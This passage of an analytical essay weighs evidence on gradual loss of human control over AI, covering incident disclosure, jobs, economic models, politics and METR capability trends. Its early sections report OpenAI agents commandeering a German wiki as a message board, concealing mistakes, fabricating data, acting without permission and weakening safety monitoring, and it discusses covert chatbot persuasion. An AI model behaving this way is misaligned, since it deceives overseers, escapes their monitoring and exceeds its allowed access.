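The first delay, of up to 54 days, is an example of the volume gap. OpenAI discovered the breach in a retrospective review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs, far more than people could follow as they happened. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, OpenAI did not know about the problem in time to stop it.

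The next 29 days of delay came from slow reporting rather than the speed of AI. OpenAI knew about the incident but had not told the Australian government. When it did, it wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the warning then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Better reporting rules could remove most of this second delay, even if agents keep getting faster.

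OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, the breach was probably a Deviation, since it did limited harm and people could contain it. The same delay would be much more serious with an agent that copied passwords or left itself a way back in.

Like the Medicare case, another incident from earlier in the year became known late. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site and used it as a message board, and the company did not disclose this for weeks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of cases from training or evaluation in which models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, fabricated data or acted without permission. The company also promised more systematic disclosure, according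 to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

By mid-October, the total had reached 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Later that month, OpenAI reported cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

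Cases of concealment or weakened monitoring are closer to active loss of control than anything in the Claude conversations. The slow response is a separate, passive problem that would exist even if every agent's mistake were innocent. Since many of the cases arose in training or testing, they don't show how often agents misbehave for ordinary customers.

### Failures that leave no record

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how many occur, how many it detects and how many it discloses. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year, detects 20% of them and publishes half of those, so the public sees 10. The next year it has only 50 incidents but detects 60% and again publishes half, so the public sees 15. The published count has risen even though the company has become safer. For the same reason, OpenAI's 19 cases do not show that its agents are less safe than those of a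 rival that has published none.

Companies also have to decide what counts as a reportable incident. OpenAI had regarded the wiki case as another instance of misalignment, similar to ones it had already shared. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, including behaviour that doesn't look like a conventional security incident. Until one exists, differences between companies' reports may reflect different definitions as much as different system behaviour.

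Usage logs miss failures too. Claude Code's logs record when a user stops the agent, but a serious bug that the user accepts looks the same in the logs as good work. The bug may turn up a year later in another company's system, where nobody connects it to that session. Planting known errors would reveal some of what users miss. Anthropic could also randomly assign new users different approval settings and compare how many mistakes reach the finished code. That would help show whether automatic approval worsens oversight or merely appeals to people who supervise differently.

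Most of the usage data come from Anthropic, which chose the questions and used its own models to classify the answers. It has since let outside research groups analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic, it could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the groups could publish inconvenient results. This makes the evidence more independent, but it still covers only the users of a company that agreed to be studied. Outsiders cannot tell whether firms that run agents on their own computers and publish nothing have better oversight than Anthropic's customers or almost none.

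## Evidence from work, politics and culture

The largest claim in the argument for gradual loss of control is about whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues hold that people lose influence once economies, states and cultures can function without them. Records from AI companies, even if complete, would describe only the people who use the companies' products. Employment figures, elections and listening habits can partly test the broader claim.

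The claim is that institutions come to need people less and that people lose influence as a result. Most of the data bear only on the first part, which doesn't establish the second, because a country could need far fewer workers and still do what its voters want.

### Missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, there are about 31.9 million such jobs, against 33.4 million on the earlier path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. So roughly half of the shortfall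 is jobs that existed in 2023, and the rest is growth that did not happen.

Firms are hiring fewer entry-level workers but have mostly not laid off the ones they have. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. One would expect this pattern if firms were giving AI the routine work they used to give beginners.

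The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, which discourages firms from expanding, and many companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The timing also suggests that AI isn't the only cause, because white-collar employment was already falling in 2023, when language models could do much less office work than they can now.

The size of the gap also depends on the trend line. The missing jobs are about 4.5% of the predicted total. The same gap would have appeared by 2026 if white-collar employment had, for any reason, grown two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than the trend since 2019.

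More recent figures point the other way. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that American employers had 214,000 more openings in October than in September. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. These gains exceed the total increase, so openings in the rest of the economy fell slightly. Layoffs stayed near historic lows, at 1% of employment. But the hiring rate did not change, and one good month is weak evidence about a gap that built up over years.

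### Young workers in exposed occupations

Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI gives better evidence of its effect on employment than a national trend does, because interest rates and recessions affect both groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made this comparison with records from the payroll company ADP in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with less exposed ones, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

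The 19% figure is the relative gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 jobs each group had at the start, the more exposed group had 89 at the end and the less exposed group had 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

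Some details fit AI better than other explanations. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to complement their own work. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and when they controlled for exposure to higher interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

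Other details weaken the case. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, so part of it may reflect a poor market for young graduates in general. Some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. According to McKinsey Quarterly, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes novices harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have settled the cause. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

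The finding matters for oversight even if total employment holds up. Young people lost ground in jobs that rely on *codified* knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on *tacit* knowledge, learned through practice and mentoring. Reviewers need tacit knowledge to notice that an AI's work looks wrong. If firms hire fewer beginners now, they will have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years, and the shortage will not show up in today's unemployment rate or output.

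### An economy that would not miss its workers

These data describe an economy that still depends heavily on people. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages and growth if it no longer did. He assumes AGI in a broad sense, meaning that machines can do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

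For each type of work ω, the amount done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω).

L is the work people do, Q is the computing power assigned to the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 50 for translating a contract, then 100 units of computing power can translate two.

Restrepo divides work into two types. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. *Supplementary* work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, can stay fixed without holding growth back.

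By one line of reasoning, machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, even if people specialise in whatever computers do least well. Suppose computers produced all the energy and people handled all the deliveries. Energy output would keep growing while deliveries stayed the same, until deliveries held back the whole economy. Firms would then put computing power into deliveries too. People may still work beside machines on bottleneck tasks, but only supplementary work can remain exclusively human.

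In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + C).

Here Q is the economy's total computing power, C is the computing power needed to replicate everything that workers do, and A converts computing power into output. People and computers now simply add up, so the economy can grow by adding computers alone. Workers earn A × C in total, and their share of income is C/(Q + C). With A = 1 and C = 100, the effect of more computing power is:

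| Computing power (Q) | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Labour's share of income falls towards zero even though nobody in the table takes a pay cut. Wages stop rising because no employer will pay a translator more than a computer costs to do the same work. The same limit applies to supplementary jobs, which employers would also automate if wages rose above it.

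The model gives no dates. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for the economy's present computing capacity and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Using the lower brain estimate, eight billion people have about 80,000 times the economy's computing capacity, which would have to double about 16 times to match theirs. This comparison is very rough, because software may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

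### What happens to wages

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy, workers outside the zone must produce at least that much, because otherwise moving people into it would raise total output. Since workers in the model earn what they add to output, total wages cannot fall below the old level.

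Individual workers can still lose a great deal. Wages adjust gradually if computing power is what limits automation, but if the obstacle is a missing technique, firms may automate a job as soon as someone discovers that technique. Specialists whose skills were the only way to do an essential task would then suddenly stop being scarce, and their pay would fall to the cost of the computing power that replaces them.

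The reassuring result about total wages depends on people and computing power being the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which a fixed resource like these accounts for 10% of production. In one simulation, wages peaked after about ten years, even though some tasks always remained for people to do. Restrepo replies that AI would also expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise, though workers who own no land could still be worse off.

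Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, doubt the result for another reason. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work, so going from partial to full automation could leave them worse off. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

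Labour's share of income need not fall to zero if some essential task cannot be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work that no amount of computing power can replace. In its main example, labour keeps a fixed share of income equal to the weight of physical work in production. If that weight is 0.3, workers receive 30% of income however many computers there are. This result holds only if the task is essential and can never be automated. It would fail if a robot could do the task, even a very expensive one.

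*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a different reply, arguing that the cost of human verification, rather than the cost of automation, will limit growth. Firms that run AI agents without checking them would produce "counterfeit utility", output that looks valuable but drains the economy. On this view, firms would still need people to direct the work, check it and accept liability for it. But people are valuable as checkers only while they can tell good work from bad, which participants in the confirmation-bias experiments often could not.

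### Whether a smaller share of income means less political influence

People keep their votes when their share of national income falls, but their other sources of political influence are less secure. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income, of which workers earn 60. Decades later it produces 2,000 and workers earn 80. They earn a third more, but their share has fallen from 60% to 4%. If the state taxes all income at the same rate, their share of its revenue falls by the same amount. A general strike would once have cut off most of the state's revenue, but now would barely affect it. Restrepo writes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", but that after AGI it would not.

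Thompson and colleagues suggest that if the owners of AI companies became vastly richer than everyone else, they might gain enough political power to change how income is distributed. Workers might then be paid less than they add to output, whereas Restrepo's model assumes they are paid the full amount. His wage result therefore depends on a political balance that a collapse in labour's share of income could upset.

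The public's share of income can be larger than labour's share. If every citizen owned part of the computing power, wages could fall to almost nothing while the public still received all the income. Restrepo mentions two ways to share the gains: a universal income, and treating computing power as a public resource, like land. A payment that the government can cut gives people less security than property they own, though governments can also seize property. Either arrangement would be easier to win while the economy still needs workers, because workers could strike for it.

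Job losses could also increase political pressure for a time, because millions of angry voters are hard to ignore. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, told the Associated Press that unemployment could reach a level that would destabilise American democracy (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). This resembles the unrest that Jedlička expects, and it is most likely during a sudden transition, when many people lose income at once. A slow decline in hiring gives fewer people an obvious grievance, because someone who never got a job cannot easily tell whether AI was the reason.

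A fall in labour's share of income would remove some of the reasons governments have to listen to people, but not all of them. No democracy has yet existed in which workers earn 4% of income, and the employment data from 2026 show nothing close to that.

### Dependence on Chinese models

Governments and firms can also lose influence by adopting something they later cannot remove. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as the report's examples. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

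The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes this adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models. It warns that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. It cites the precedent of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

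This is a good example of how lock-in begins. Each carrier made a reasonable purchase, an official warning did not stop them, and every purchase made the decision more expensive to reverse. The committee also found that much of the current use of Chinese models is hard to track, which makes it hard for a government to remove them.

The comparison supports the mechanism better than the warning. Replacing a mobile network means sending crews to thousands of towers. A firm that uses a model to answer customers' questions may be able to switch to another in weeks, although it would have to repeat its testing and any customisation. The forecast that switching would take years is based on the telecommunications case, not on any measurement of how long firms take to change models. The committees also want to build up American alternatives, which gives them a reason to stress the danger.

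An American replacement would end the dependence on China but leave firms just as dependent on AI. The report is about dependence on China, while the argument for gradual loss of control concerns whether a company could do the work if no suitable model were available. Open weights reduce one kind of dependence, because the supplier cannot switch off a copy that a customer already has, but a government that wants the model gone cannot switch off that copy either.

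### Governments and voters that said no

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, showing that officials could stop a leading AI company at short notice. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now licenses such models in practice, although a June executive order called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

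The government-ordered withdrawal of Anthropic's models for 19 days is strong evidence against any claim that governments have already lost the ability to intervene. One order to one company was enough because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls. The same order would have no effect on a Chinese model running on thousands of private machines. Such a short withdrawal is also weak evidence about whether a government could withdraw a system that hospitals and banks had relied on for years.

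Officials can have control over AI without the public having it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was refusing in early November to release information about an AI testing framework. Voters who cannot see the rules have little say in whether officials use them well.

Voters had a more direct say over data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures that would restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about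 utility bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes support Jedlička's expectation that people will resist, and they affect data centres, which AI companies need. They also show that people can obstruct a model without understanding it. But the voters were objecting to effects on their own neighbourhoods, and a company that loses in one town can build in another. If data centres became quiet and clean and lowered local bills, much of this opposition might disappear while AI kept taking over decisions elsewhere. The measures are best read as evidence that local democracy still works on visible problems.

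### Music that few people hear

AI already produces a great deal of cultural content. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the music-streaming service Deezer reported that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams.

In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent: somebody used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If that rate still held and AI tracks had 2% of all streams, people listening to AI tracks would account for about 0.3% of all streams. Human musicians can therefore stop being the main producers of new recordings and still keep their audience.

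But comparing uploads with streams exaggerates the failure of AI music. Every new track competes with decades of older recordings, and most new songs by human musicians also get very few plays. A fairer test would compare AI and human tracks uploaded on the same day.

Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which partly explains their low share of streams. That share therefore does not measure what listeners would choose without the policy. A rival that paid lower royalties on AI music would have a financial reason to recommend more of it, and many people who play music while they work might not notice. The figures show that a company that controls distribution can limit AI's cultural influence, but other companies may choose not to.

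### Open and covert persuasion

AI could also influence culture by changing what people believe. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more convincing than a change in questionnaire answers because the donors gave up money.

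Persuasion that people don't notice would be a greater threat to control than open persuasion, since they cannot argue with it or walk away. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

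This result is reassuring for those who fear that everyday assistants are quietly changing people's politics. The most natural explanation for the small effect is that scattered remarks present far less evidence than a focused argument. The covert chatbot could make its case only when the subject came up, which is rare with someone who mostly asks for recipes. The small effect may therefore reflect how rarely people discuss economic policy with a chatbot as much as their ability to resist its influence. Covert influence could work differently on subjects people raise often, such as health or relationships.

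Even 1 point could matter if a chatbot with tens of millions of users pushed them all in the same direction before a close election. The open conversation has a large effect, but people have to agree to talk, they know what is happening, and a rival can offer them a chatbot that argues the other side.

Neither experiment tests Kulveit and colleagues' claim about culture. In both, people decided what the AI should argue for, so a successful chatbot increases the influence of whoever runs it. That can concentrate power among a few people without reducing the power of humanity as a whole. Testing the claim about culture would require tracking ideas that AI systems produce and spread without anyone choosing them, and checking whether those ideas displace human ones.

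### Early and late signs

Some of the best-known statistics would show a loss of influence only after it had become hard to reverse. By the time labour's share of income has fallen to a few per cent, for example, workers have already lost the power to strike for a larger share. Average income is a worse indicator, because in Restrepo's model it keeps rising as labour's share falls. Unemployment can also stay low for years while firms hire fewer beginners, as the American figures illustrate.

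Changes among the workers most exposed to AI can come before changes in the whole economy, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses payroll data to track hiring by age and occupation. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reports that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1% in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard data can miss jobs created by new technology. A count of vanished jobs may therefore overstate the overall loss.

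Employment measures how much the economy needs people, and influence needs measures of its own:

| Measure | When it would change | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of beginners in exposed occupations | Early | Interest rates and remote work also affect it |
| Time an organisation needs to replace its AI or work without it | Early | A short test may not reveal lost skills |
| How often staff overrule an AI's recommendation | Early | Fewer reversals may mean the AI has improved |
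| Share of public revenue that comes from wages | Fairly early | Tax reforms change it too |
| Whether laws follow the majority when AI owners disagree | Fairly late | AI may have shaped what the majority wants |
| Labour's share of national income | Late | The public may own the computing power |
| Average income | May never fall | It can rise while influence disappears |

The time needed to go back to working without AI is probably the most useful of these measures, because it shows directly how reversible a decision is. An agency that could return to manual work in a day last year and needs a month this year has become more dependent, even if its service has improved. The 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models tested this at every firm using them, and a survey of how those firms coped would help show how dependent they already were.

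## Measured trends in AI capability

How quickly an organisation comes to rely on AI depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Researchers track this improvement by timing how long people take to do tasks that are also given to AI, by combining test scores, and by measuring how well models predict text. None of these methods directly measures the capability gap between AI and the people who oversee it, because they compare AI with hired contractors, exam questions or earlier models.

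### Timing people to measure machines

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure, the *time horizon*. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. Most of the researchers worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

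METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve can be written as

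P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h = 40 hours and k = 1, the agent succeeds at half of 40-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks. For 99% success, the tasks can be only about 24 minutes long. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so the 24 minutes is only an illustration. But someone deciding whether to accept an agent's work unread needs a figure of that kind much more than the 50% horizon.

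An agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 40 hours, though agents usually finish several times faster than people. That rate is an average across tasks that vary in difficulty for the agent. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer who knew which tasks fell into each group could safely ignore many of them, but the horizon doesn't provide that information.

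### From a working week to a working month

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

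Suppose the horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026, when METR published its update. A working month is about 167 hours, or 4.2 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 2.1 times (log₂ 4.2) to reach it. The table shows when that would happen at the latest doubling time and at the slower doubling time from the whole record. The last column assumes that the 80% horizon starts at 10 hours, as in the example above.

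| Doubling time | Working month at 50% success | Working month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 196.5 days | December 2027 | January 2029 |

The slower doubling time delays the projected date for 50% success by six months. Requiring 80% success rather than 50% delays the date by seven months at the fast rate and 13 months at the slow one, so the choice of success rate affects the date at least as much as the choice of trend.

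The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would move the dates by about four months at the fast rate or eight at the slow one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

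Long tasks are especially hard to measure because there are few of them and METR has often had to estimate how long people would take. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this estimate did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks, but people's times for these are also estimates.

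Uncertainty can hide fast progress as well as exaggerate it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a METR researcher extended the trend in January and forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours, about one working week, near the top of her expected range.

Even an accurate doubling time may not describe steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that AI had nearly as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth before 2025 came from this easier range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises much more regularly with task length, so the recent doublings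 are harder to dismiss.

### Shorter horizons in real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who do them start with no knowledge of the project. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task in far less time. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they succeed substantially less often when people review the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

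Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks hugely overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. He estimates that the leading models of 1 September 2026 have a benchmark time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

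These ratios are high partly because they compare different models. When Naam matches each company's model with its own estimated benchmark horizon, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can never reach 80%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction fits METR's own findings. It would be a serious mistake to leave an agent alone with a week's worth of work because its benchmark horizon is 40 hours.

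### Faster progress at Anthropic

Horizons describe models that companies have released. To study progress inside a company, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

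The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were closer to 1.3 or 3.

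METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Data on staff and computing power would have let its researchers examine the main alternative explanations, that Anthropic had hired more people or bought more computers. Outsiders cannot check these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason to withhold the evidence, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

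Some public evidence points towards AI-assisted research. AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates deserve little weight by themselves. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted earlier research showing that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

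*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of online comments, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause, and Anthropic may simply have had the same speed-up a year later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what has kept it going, which can't be settled from the published scores. A further acceleration at Anthropic, without a comparable change in training methods or computing power, would be much stronger evidence that AI was responsible.

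Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. Even a developer with all the internal data can therefore have trouble recognising when it has crossed its own warning threshold.

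### How AI research speeds up AI

If AI helps researchers find better training methods, the next AI can help them more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must help researchers to double the overall rate of progress.

AI progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, which get more out of the same computers. Suppose two-thirds of normal progress comes from methods and one-third from extra computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2. If the split is half and half, they must improve three times as fast.

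Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(research work × experimental computing power).

With the same computers, tripling the rate of discovery therefore takes nine times as much research work. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she thinks it would take perhaps ten times as much work today. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is better than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate.

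The calculation shows that a modest-looking doubling would require an enormous change in how research is done. It works backwards from the acceleration, so it does not establish that AI was the cause.

Whether the loop accelerates further depends on whether improvements in AI outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a hypothetical example, AI's research ability first doubles in 12 months. If each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the first four take 33 months in total. If each takes a quarter longer, they take 69 months. The first doubling takes 12 months in both cases, so observers could not tell them apart from a single year of fast progress.

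Experiments are one limit on the loop. A researcher with ten ideas a day gains little if the company's computers can test only one. Another limit is work that AI does not speed up. Kwa, who also worked on the time horizon, considers a case in which coding takes half of researchers' time and the rest of their work is equally essential. Even if coding became instant, they could at most double their output, by spending all their time on the other half. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The limit would rise if AI learned to do more of the remaining work, but that work includes deciding whether the research is going in a good direction, and handing that decision to AI would remove a point of human control.

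### How well models predict text

Before a language model learns to follow instructions, developers train it on a large body of text to predict what comes next. This stage is called *pretraining*, and *loss* measures the model's remaining error:

loss = average of −ln(p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that really came next. A model that always gives the right piece a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. Raising the chance to 60% lowers the loss to 0.51.

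In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss (a measure of prediction error) for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, a model that typically gave the right piece of text a 50% chance would give it about 58% a year later, compared with 51% at the old rate. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

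An online comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The sevenfold acceleration may therefore come from comparing a stall with the catch-up that followed. Over the four years to November 2026, the two fitted lines give an average fall of about 0.047 a year, roughly twice the old rate. This explanation seems at least as likely as a lasting sevenfold acceleration. The sample of text was also small, as OpenAI admits.

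Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. More recently, loss has fallen sharply without a matching jump in two capability indices, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

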